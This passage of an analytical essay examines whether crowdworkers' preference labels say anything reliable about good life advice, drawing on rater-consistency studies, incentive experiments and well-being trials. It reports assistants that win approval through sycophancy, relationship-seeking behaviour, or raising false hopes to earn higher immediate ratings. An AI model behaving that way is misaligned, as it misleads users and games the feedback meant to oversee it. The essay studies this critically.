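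Both rates are questionable. For PRISM, an appendix reports a rate of 55% among 43,933 pairs at the same similarity threshold, without explaining the difference. For PluriHarms, the observations come from only seven pairs of requests, and in four of those pairs the two requests differ in a way that should affect the score. For example, one request asks for a story about children tormenting a cat, and its partner asks for a more graphic version. By the appendix's definitions, about 106 of the 240 supposed inconsistencies involved someone giving the higher score to the request that the researchers considered worse.

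The other three pairs are better evidence, because each pair is essentially the same request in different words. People's two scores were usually close (within 15 points 71% of the time), but the change in wording sometimes moved them far apart (more than 30 points 17% of the time). One person scored a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 in one wording and 0 in the other. Large gaps were much more common for the reactor requests (24%) than for two harmless questions about the education of Goldman Sachs executives (5%).

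The researchers also found 44 cases in PRISM where one person had scored the same response to the same prompt, from the same model, at least 15 points apart. The average gap was 35 points. One person scored the greeting "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers sorted the cases by probable cause:

| Subject of the exchange | Cases | Non-attitude | Constructed preference | Misread or confused task | Real but unsettled view |
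|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greetings, thanks and similar | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Facts | 8 | 7 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Opinion or taste | 10 | 0 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Ethics or politics | 4 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Writing and other tasks | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 44 | 25 | 14 | 4 | 1 |

Non-attitudes are the largest group, at 57%, but they all come from small talk and factual questions. The accountant's question is closer to the exchanges about opinion or ethics, where the researchers classified most cases as constructed preferences. In one of these exchanges, a chatbot declined to take a side on whether Kanye West is a good role model, and the same person scored the reply twice, at 87 and 54. The reply could seem balanced or evasive, depending on what the reader had in mind, and so could a reply that told the accountant "it depends".

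The table partly reflects how the researchers sorted the cases. They called a case a non-attitude when they couldn't think of a plausible preference about the exchange, so greetings were almost certain to end up in that column. They acknowledge that other researchers might classify borderline cases differently, and that an extreme non-attitude can look exactly like a very unstable constructed preference. They also examined only inconsistent answers, so the 57% isn't an estimate of how many labels are non-attitudes. They matched the prompt, response and model but apparently not the earlier conversation, and someone might reasonably score the same "You're welcome!" differently after a useful exchange than after a frustrating one.

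It is also unclear how far results about scores apply to pairwise labels. Suppose a rater scores the leave response at 80 and the stay response at 60 on Monday, then gives them 60 and 40 on Friday. Each score has fallen by 20 points, but the rater would choose the leave response on both days. Pairwise labels may therefore be steadier than scores when one response is clearly better, but a small change of mood could reverse the label when the two are close. Few examples in either dataset are about how to live, so nobody knows whether clear or close pairs are more common on that subject.

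### Harm verdicts that flipped

Ghafouri and colleagues then asked whether unstable raters change the overall result. They grouped the PluriHarms requests into themes such as privacy and self-harm, and calculated a ratio for each person and theme:

inconsistency ratio = variance of the person's scores within the theme / average variance in random sets of that person's scores

A ratio near 1 means someone's scores for requests about privacy vary as much as their scores for unrelated requests. Most people averaged below 1, so their answers weren't random. Those with ratios below the median rated requests 13.2 points more harmful on average.

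The researchers next simulated the small panels common in practice. They repeatedly drew five people and called a request harmful if the majority scored it above 50. Excluding the less consistent half of the raters reversed the verdict on 18.6% of requests, according to the main text. The appendix instead gives counts of 17 requests when only the more consistent half votes and 11 when only the less consistent half does, and it isn't clear how these relate to the 18.6%.

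The result is decent evidence that verdicts can depend on which raters a company keeps. It doesn't show that the consistent raters were right, and the researchers leave open whether filtering would produce better reward models. The ratio also has a weakness, because requests on one theme can differ greatly in how harmful they are. A rater who sees no harm in a question about how schools record grades, but serious harm in a request for pupils' personal details, will have a high ratio for privacy, while one who scores everything about schools at 90 will have a low ratio. Filtering out people with high ratios may therefore remove some who look closely at each case. If a company applied a similar filter to advice about jobs, it might keep the raters who always choose "stay" and lose those who decide case by case.

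In the study, age, education, politics and the other personal characteristics in the data explained very little of the inconsistency, which varied more between themes than between people. This suggests that a company could not get steadier labels simply by hiring a different kind of rater. Carelessness is probably not the whole explanation either, since the researchers report that inconsistencies persisted among people who passed attention checks.

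### Clear rules, bonuses and a known answer

Better conditions can improve labels when the task has a right answer. In *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators*, Laux, Stephany and Liefgreen (2024) asked 307 people to judge whether building entrances in 100 photographs were barrier-free for wheelchair users. The researchers randomly assigned each person one of three sets of instructions. The full rules allowed no steps, accepted a doorstep of up to two centimetres, and required any ramp to have a handrail. The second set omitted some of this detail. The third was a vague standard that wheelchair users must be able to enter without another person's help.

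Some participants could earn a £3 bonus on top of their basic £4.50. The researchers would check ten of their answers at random and pay the bonus if at least eight were correct.

People with the full rules were right 85.6% of the time, compared with 76.8% for the incomplete rules and 74.9% for the vague standard. The bonus for correct answers raised accuracy only from 78.2% to 80.1% overall, and its effect was statistically significant only among people with the full rules, who reached 86.7%. It also made people spend 27% longer on each photograph. Payment per task, by contrast, gives people a reason to hurry.

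Laux and colleagues could measure accuracy because one of them had already labeled the photographs using the full rules. If a participant with the vague standard thought a wheelchair user could easily manage a gentle ramp without a handrail, the study would have counted that answer as an error, although it might be a fair reading of the standard. So participants given the rules did better partly because they knew how the researchers defined a correct answer. That is no problem for an organisation that has settled what "barrier-free" means and wants its staff to apply the definition.

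The accountant's question has no such answer key, so a company that wanted to pay a bonus for accuracy would have to treat something else as correct, such as its staff's answer or the majority's. Suppose a rater believes that leaving would be better for the accountant but thinks there is a 70% chance that the expected answer is "stay". If the bonus is £3, the rater would earn an average of £2.10 by marking the "stay" response as better and 90p by labelling honestly. The bonus therefore gives the rater a reason to choose "stay" that has nothing to do with which response is better.

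Accuracy targets, like bonuses, give raters a reason to choose the answer the company expects. AWU-CWA and TechEquity spoke to a GlobalLogic worker in Texas who had to reach 97% accuracy when rating AI responses, using written guidance that didn't cover many of the responses. Fraizer reports the same target for content moderators at the company. A rater whose honest opinions about life decisions matched the expected answer 60% of the time would reach 97% only by working out what the company wanted. A former Outlier worker complained that the projects were "subjective but they like to say it is objective."

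A company could still use this approach for the parts of advice that have right answers. For example, it could pay raters to check whether each response describes the pension correctly, and separately ask which option they think would be better for the accountant, without rewarding either answer.

### When everyone works under the same pressure

Developers often assume that individual raters' mistakes will cancel out in a large dataset. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, explain when this would fail. They suppose that a rater's state, such as being rested or under strain, affects how much the rater likes each response. The reward model learns from the average over all the states in which people worked:

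P(A preferred to B) = average over states s of 1/(1 + exp(−(r_A,s − r_B,s)))

Here r_A,s is the score that a rater in state s would give response A. Collecting more labels will average out the effects of raters' states if those effects are independent and centered on a stable preference, but not if most raters work under the same strain and it shifts their choices in the same direction.

Suppose 40% of rested raters would choose the stay response, but 65% of hurried raters choose it because it looks more authoritative. If hurried raters produce 80% of the labels, the stay response wins 0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 65%, or 60%, of comparisons. The reward model then learns to score the stay response higher, although most rested raters favor leaving.

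Working under the same conditions can also make raters' errors similar, so a large dataset contains less independent information than its size suggests. If the errors of any two raters had a correlation of 0.05, 1,000 labels on one pair would give about as much information as 20 independent ones.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present this as a hypothesis with a plan for testing it and don't claim to have found the bias in any particular model. They note that most public evidence of psychological strain comes from content moderation and safety labeling, and that there is less evidence about preference ranking, especially ranking supportive conversations. Strain could carry over to preference ranking when the same people do both kinds of work, but dataset users rarely know what a rater did earlier in the day.

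There is even less direct evidence about comparisons of life advice. The labor surveys describe working conditions without measuring their effect on labels, the wheelchair access experiment used photographs, and PRISM and PluriHarms contain scores rather than comparisons. When raters judge advice about leaving a job, haste probably makes them rely more on its surface features, but the size of the effect is unknown.

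### Judges and doctors are busy too

A critic could object that judges and doctors are also paid and often rushed, yet people rely on their decisions. If pay and time pressure disqualified a judgment, they would disqualify almost all professional judgments.

Being paid doesn't by itself disqualify someone from judging. A judge on a fixed salary earns the same whichever side wins, which satisfies Rawls's condition that the judge should have nothing to gain from the verdict. The judge can also adjourn to hear more evidence, and a higher court can review the decision. A doctor with ten minutes can order a blood test or ask the patient to come back next week, and often learns whether the treatment worked. A rater usually has none of these opportunities. Doctors' quick judgments become more reliable with experience partly because they see patients again, but a rater can compare thousands of responses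 about careers without learning which advice was good.

The comparison also weakens the critic's case. If a clinic paid doctors only for the number of patients they saw, or docked their pay whenever a diagnosis differed from what head office expected, patients would have good reason to trust those diagnoses less.

What the labels measure depends on whether raters are paid to judge carefully or to work fast and match an expected answer. Raters on a short timer still give their honest opinion, but it is poorly informed. A penalty for missing the expected answer can lead them to give that answer instead of their own opinion.

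A company could afford to remove the pressures of time and pay on a small scale. At $15 an hour, half an hour on a comparison costs $7.50, compared with $1.25 for five minutes. For $7,500, the company could collect 1,000 half-hour labels on questions about how to live, and it could pay raters the same if they answer "I can't tell".

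## When labels are evidence that an option is valuable

Many of the thousands of raters who label a large dataset have left a job, moved home or worked with a relative, and nearly all have watched someone else do so. They know that a steady income matters and that resentment can build up between siblings. Most of them would meet Rawls's modest requirements for intelligence and general knowledge. They can see that a response telling the accountant to resign tonight and spend her pension on a tractor is reckless, even if they know nothing about farming.

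A defender of labels can add that no single rater has to be reliable. If one rater daydreams about the countryside and another grew up on a farm and hated it, their errors may cancel when a company combines their labels. Condorcet's jury theorem formalizes this idea.

### What a majority adds

The theorem applies only if the question has a right answer. For five independent raters who each have a chance p of being right, the chance of a correct majority is the sum of the chances that exactly three, four or five of them are right:

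P(majority right) = 10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

If p is 0.6, the result is the 68% calculated earlier. If p is 0.45, it is 0.276 + 0.113 + 0.018, or 41%, which makes the majority less reliable than a single rater. A larger panel would be even less reliable. So the defence depends on raters being right more than half the time on questions like the accountant's, and without an answer key nobody can directly count how often they are.

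A close vote adds very little evidence even when the assumptions hold. If p is 0.6, each vote for leaving multiplies the odds that leaving is better by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and each vote for staying divides them by 1.5. In a three-to-two vote for leaving, two votes on each side cancel out, which leaves one vote for leaving. Someone who began with even odds should now think there is a 60% chance that leaving is better, the same as if they had asked one rater who voted for leaving. Five votes out of five for leaving would raise that chance to 88%.

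Independence is the more doubtful assumption. Suppose raters lean towards caution. On the 70% of questions where the cautious option happens to be better, each rater is right 75% of the time, and on the other 30%, each is right 25% of the time. They are still right 60% of the time on average, but they now tend to be wrong together. The table gives the chance that the majority picks the better option:

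| Number of raters | Independent, each right 60% of the time | Independent, each right 45% of the time | Right 60% of the time on average, with a shared lean towards caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 45% | 60% |
| 5 | 68% | 41% | 66% |
| 101 | 98% | 16% | 70% |

In the last column, accuracy never rises above 70%, however many raters the company hires. On the questions the majority gets wrong, about three-quarters of the raters choose the same wrong answer. An analyst who assumed the raters judged independently would treat that margin as close to proof that the majority was right.

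Raters also share their evidence, because they all read the same message. If 55% of the people who might have sent those 200 words would do better on the farm, the best possible reader would always choose leaving for the farm and be right 55% of the time. A thousand such readers would be no more accurate than one.

Two raters can disagree without either being wrong. Xu, Santosh and Plank (2025), in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, cite an analysis of two public preference datasets in which raters disagreed on more than 30% of examples. Fewer than a quarter of those disagreements were pure error. If raters disagree because some put family before money and others don't, combining their labels doesn't correct a mistake, and the result depends on how many of each the company happened to hire.

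### Ruling out a bad option

Labels are better evidence when an option would be bad for almost anyone who could have sent the message. If it would be bad for 95% of them, a rater who knows nothing else about the accountant can reject it and be right 95% of the time. Resigning before she has seen the farm's accounts is probably such an option, as is cutting off her sister after one quarrel. If raters reject such advice by a wide margin, that is decent evidence against the option, provided they noticed the danger and weren't merely put off by the writing. A narrow margin between two sensible responses is much weaker evidence about which life is better.

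Experts' judgments give some support for this. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (2025), Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues recruited clinicians, occupational coaches and relationship counsellors to grade advice from 0 (not harmful) to 4 (severely harmful), then trained a small language model to predict the grades. The model separated safe from harmful advice with 96% accuracy but predicted the exact grade only 70% of the time. The comparison is a little unfair, since guessing between two answers is easier than guessing among five, and the two-way version left out the middle grade. The graders were also professionals, and crowdworkers' grades might be harder to predict.

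An ordinary pairwise label can't record that an option is unacceptable, because a bad option is still preferred to a worse one. *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark for when an assistant should use a remembered preference, used a format that can. Two annotators marked every acceptable reply in 400 situations, and could say that they were uncertain or that no reply was acceptable. At least one annotator rejected all the replies in 46 situations, where a forced choice would still have produced a winner. Both did so in only 20 of these, so judging that no reply is acceptable isn't always easy.

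In the accountant's case, this format could show that raters consider both the office and the farm worthwhile, which is the judgment Raz's theory requires.

### Whether people benefit from advice they approve of

A good way to check people's approval of advice is to see what happens to them afterwards. Luettgau and colleagues, most of whom work at the UK government's AI Security Institute, did this with 2,302 people from a representative British sample. Each person talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had sought personal advice reported following it, compared with 59.5% of the control group, who had also received suggestions. People followed high-stakes advice about as often as low-stakes advice.

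The personal advice did not measurably improve well-being compared with talking about hobbies. Luettgau and colleagues combined ten questionnaires on topics such as mood, anxiety and depression into one well-being score. Immediately after the conversation, the advice group scored slightly lower than the hobbies group. At follow-up, the estimated difference was −0.02, with a 95% interval from −0.07 to 0.04.

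People who followed the advice gained 0.11 more than people who ignored it. But in the control group, people who followed suggestions about their hobbies gained 0.17 more than those who didn't. Acting on almost any plan may cheer people up, or people who are ready for a change may both act more and feel better.

These results don't show that the advice was bad. The control group also talked to an AI and may have benefited from it, people reported their own behavior, and three weeks is far too short to judge a change of career. Still, acting on advice is a more serious form of approval than clicking on a response, and in this trial even acting on it was weak evidence that the advice had done people any particular good.

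In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) found a clearer gap between appeal and benefit. They altered the internal activations of an open model to make it more or less relationship-seeking. The more relationship-seeking versions joked, claimed to have feelings and acted as if they were invested in the user. Each of 2,028 British adults talked to one of five versions every weekday for four weeks.

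In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging, out of 100, than the versions that kept their distance. By the twentieth session, the gap had fallen to 4 points. Over the month, people did not find the relationship-seeking versions more helpful, and at the end the two groups had indistinguishable emotional and social health. Yet people who had used the relationship-seeking versions scored about six points higher both on sadness when conversations ended and on inclination to seek AI companionship in future.

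Kirk and colleagues conclude that short-term preferences of the kind used in training overestimate people's long-term approval of this behavior. A rater who compares two opening replies judges them when the friendlier one's advantage is greatest. Counting how often users return wouldn't solve the problem, because their sadness at parting grew over the month while their enjoyment faded.

Ratings can also rise with time. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people talk to a model about relationships on five consecutive days. One version had access to earlier conversations, another had a profile drawn from a survey, and a third had no personal information. Ratings of usefulness, competence and closeness rose over the five days in all three groups, and personalisation had no detectable effect on the increase. People may have learned to get more out of the model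 or just grown used to it, so a higher rating on the fifth day is weak evidence that the advice had become better for them.

The study's main questions were about closeness, reliance, disclosure, comfort and regret, so it can't settle whether personalised advice improves people's lives. The British trial provides slight evidence on this. When GPT-4o had access to personal information, the share of people who followed its advice rose from 73.6% to 77.7%. People who received personalised advice had slightly higher well-being at follow-up than those whose advice wasn't personalised, but no higher than the control group.

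*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* comes closest to pairing a preference label with an outcome. In one of its studies, 500 people discussed a personal situation with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI, then chose one to continue with. Most (54.6%) chose the sycophantic one. They were more likely than the others to say that it understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice.

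A separate three-week trial with 1,364 people measured the possible effects of such a choice. Users of the sycophantic AI found their conversations more helpful than users of the neutral one did, but they did not end up better off. They were slightly less satisfied with their real social lives (5.51 compared with 5.70 on a seven-point scale), and the researchers found no difference in emotional well-being. The researchers had classed the measure of social satisfaction as exploratory.

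Other trials make it hard to generalise about AI conversations. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) tested a tool built to support students and found small improvements in loneliness and belonging compared with a control group. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) had people give up general AI assistants for a time, and found that they became less lonely and socialised more. These people had been using the assistants by choice, so regular use doesn't prove benefit.

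All these trials compare whole assistants. To test labels directly, researchers would take pairs of acceptable responses, give each user one of the two at random, and check later whether users who got the response raters preferred were better off than the others. Detecting a benefit of a tenth of a standard deviation would take roughly 1,600 people in each group, plus extra to allow for dropouts.

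### What well-being scores leave out

Suppose the accountant moves to the farm and fills in a questionnaire in February. Her score has fallen because she is tired, poorer and worried about lambing. She may still be right to think she is doing something worthwhile, and in five years she may be very glad she went. Her score may instead have risen because her sister is hiding the farm's debts from her.

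A mood questionnaire doesn't record whether the farm survived, although success matters to well-being on Raz's account. It also leaves out the sister's relief, which may be one of the accountant's main reasons for going. And because people adapt, someone who has given up hoping for interesting work may report being content without it.

Scores still matter, because months of depression are bad on nearly any theory of a good life. But as *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) argues, no single score can resolve every question about a user's interests, and researchers need to follow people beyond one session to tell momentary relief from lasting benefit. For decisions about work and family, a benefit probably has to hold for years to count as lasting.

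### Changes to the rating form

Years of follow-up are expensive, so it makes sense to improve the judgments first. The simplest change is to ask raters separately which response is better written and which option would be better for the accountant. This removes the main ambiguity in an ordinary label. The answers may still influence each other, so a company could ask different raters the second question and show them only her message and a plain one-line description of each option. Because these raters wouldn't see the responses, the company wouldn't need to swap styles between them, but the raters would still know no more about her than before.

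Written reasons help distinguish raters who chose the same response for different reasons. A developer could use the justifications that Wang and colleagues collected to set aside choices based only on tone or layout. Reasons are especially useful when someone can check them. If a rater prefers the office because the accountant "would lose her qualification", a call to her professional body could show that the rater is mistaken. But people don't always know why they chose something, and a rater who just liked the warmer response may later give a plausible reason about pensions.

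Raters also need ways to decline to rank the options. A single tie button would mix different reasons for declining, so the form could offer "both are good and I can't rank them", "neither is acceptable" and "I don't know enough" as separate choices. A company still couldn't tell from these answers which raters had thought hard before declining and which wanted to finish early.

Asking again after a delay can expose preferences that are too weak to rely on. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared replies on a five-point scale that included "about the same", and ten of them repeated their comparisons three days later. Choices they first marked "slightly better" were so inconsistent that the researchers used only the "much better" ones to test their models. Ten people is a tiny sample, and repeating comparisons can't detect a prejudice that people hold consistently.

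A delay matters more if an AI helped the person think. *Deflecting the Value Compass*, a 2026 experiment with 200 Americans, had some participants discuss a dilemma for up to ten minutes with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which had been instructed not to advocate any values or recommend an action. The conversations still temporarily shifted people's priorities towards personal interests and away from their relations with others. After such a conversation, the accountant might give more weight to her own freedom and less to her sister, so a judgment she made a week later would be a better guide to what she cares about.

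### People who have made the move

None of these changes gives raters knowledge they lack. Following Mill's test, a company could instead recruit people who have left offices for family farms. They know what the work is like in winter and how it affects a friendship between sisters.

Recruiting only people who are still farming would overstate how often the move works out. Suppose 100 people made the move. Sixty are still farming, and 50 of them are glad they went. Forty have gone back to other work, and five of them are glad they tried it. A company that recruited on farms would find that 83% were glad, compared with 55% of everyone who moved. Even a sample of everyone who moved would include only people who chose to go, and the accountant may be less suited to farming than they were.

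Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, tested a way to give experience more influence without deciding in advance who the experts are. They recruited 500 Americans, chosen to represent the country by age, sex and politics. Each participant picked one of three difficult prompts, such as one from a Christian girl considering an abortion and asking what to do. GPT-4 then interviewed the participant about what an assistant should pay attention to when it responds. When participants gave slogans, it asked about choices they had made themselves to find more specific considerations, then summarised the result on a "values card".

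Participants next read short stories, also written by GPT-4, about someone who moves from one value to another, and said whether the person had become wiser. When a majority said yes, the researchers drew an arrow from the first value to the second. The resulting network, which they call a moral graph, had 85 values and 100 arrows. They ranked the values with PageRank, the method Google developed for web pages. If people think value A is wiser than B, and D is wiser than A, both judgments add to D's score.

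One value came from a woman who had considered an abortion herself. As more people took part, it rose towards the top of the PageRank order but slipped slightly in a simple vote count. This is a promising sign that the method can pick up relevant experience, though it is only one example. The researchers left about 4% of value conflicts unranked, which is better than forcing an answer.

Most participants felt well represented (89.1%), and most thought the final graph was fair (89%). These figures are good evidence that people accept the process, but they are also approval ratings, collected soon after a session that typically lasted 15 minutes. Klingefjord and colleagues also acknowledge that the method is vulnerable to bias in the model. GPT-4 wrote each story to make the change look like a plausible gain in wisdom, so some participants may have agreed because the story was well told.

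A moral graph for the accountant's question might show that helping her notice what she would miss is wiser than listing pros and cons. That would be useful guidance for an assistant, but the graph ranks ways of advising her and doesn't rank the office against the farm.

Deliberation among raters has a related drawback. If five raters discuss the accountant's message, one who knows about agricultural tenancies can correct the other four, but a confident speaker can also mislead them, and either way their votes are no longer independent. Recording votes before and after the discussion would show how much they changed. Xu and colleagues suggest following the example of courts, which issue a single ruling but publish the dissenting opinions.

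### Ratings given in hindsight

A rater who judges advice immediately has to predict how it will turn out, and the response can influence that prediction, so an assistant can earn a higher score by raising false hopes. Asking raters after they have seen the results removes this incentive. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, had a language model simulate what would happen after the advice, then based the feedback on the simulated outcome. Raising false hopes no longer helps the assistant, because the simulation doesn't depend on what it promised.

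Researchers trained one shopping assistant on immediate feedback and another on simulated hindsight, using a language model in place of human judges. Then 200 people used the assistants to look for products that met a stated requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution. The participants rated the assistant before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement.

| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on simulated hindsight |
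|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |
| Value of the purchase (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |

People at first rated the two assistants almost the same, although one was much worse for them. Their first ratings of the assistant trained on immediate feedback did not correlate significantly with the value of the purchase.

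The experiment is strong evidence for hindsight feedback when the outcome is easy to check, such as whether a television has 8K resolution. But to simulate the accountant's next ten years, a model would have to invent the weather, the price of lamb and her relationship with her sister, and the feedback would be only as reliable as those invented details.

Real hindsight avoids this but takes years, and luck affects it. If a flood ruins the farm, the accountant may blame advice that was sensible when she got it. She also never finds out how the other life would have gone, and the farm may have changed what she wants. Averaging over many people reduces the effect of luck but not of changed values. Even so, a later rating can contain information that an early one can't. The thumbs-up data from Claude suggested this, because some users regretted messages they had sent on its advice.

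### Whether any of these methods is neutral

Even with every improvement, a sceptic could deny that the result is neutral knowledge of good lives, because someone has to decide whose experience counts, how long to wait and which outcomes to measure. A company might conclude that people should stay in their offices if it measured their mood after six weeks, but that they should leave if it measured pride in their work after ten years.

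The sceptic is right, but the objection also applies to pairwise labels. As Edelman and colleagues argue, even choosing which comparisons to collect requires some idea of what people value. A company that collects only pairwise labels makes such choices when it picks the prompts, raters and instructions. These choices are less visible, but the company still makes them, so neutrality is not a reason to prefer its method.

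A method can also produce knowledge without being neutral about values. Medicine assumes that pain and early death are bad, and clinical trials still show which drugs work. Some conclusions about how to live hold under very different assumptions about what makes a life good. If the accountant puts her pension into a farm that is secretly bankrupt, she will probably be worse off whether a good life consists of pleasure, getting what she would want if she were well informed, or succeeding at something worthwhile.

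Theories are more likely to disagree about whether the office is better than a solvent farm. A company could deal with this openly by asking people who had faced similar choices about their mood, whether they had achieved what they hoped to, and whether they would choose the same again. If all three answers favored a trial year over immediate resignation, an assistant could recommend the trial year with some confidence. If the answers conflicted over the farm, the assistant should tell the accountant how, because it is partly up to her how much weight to give comfort, achievement and her sister.
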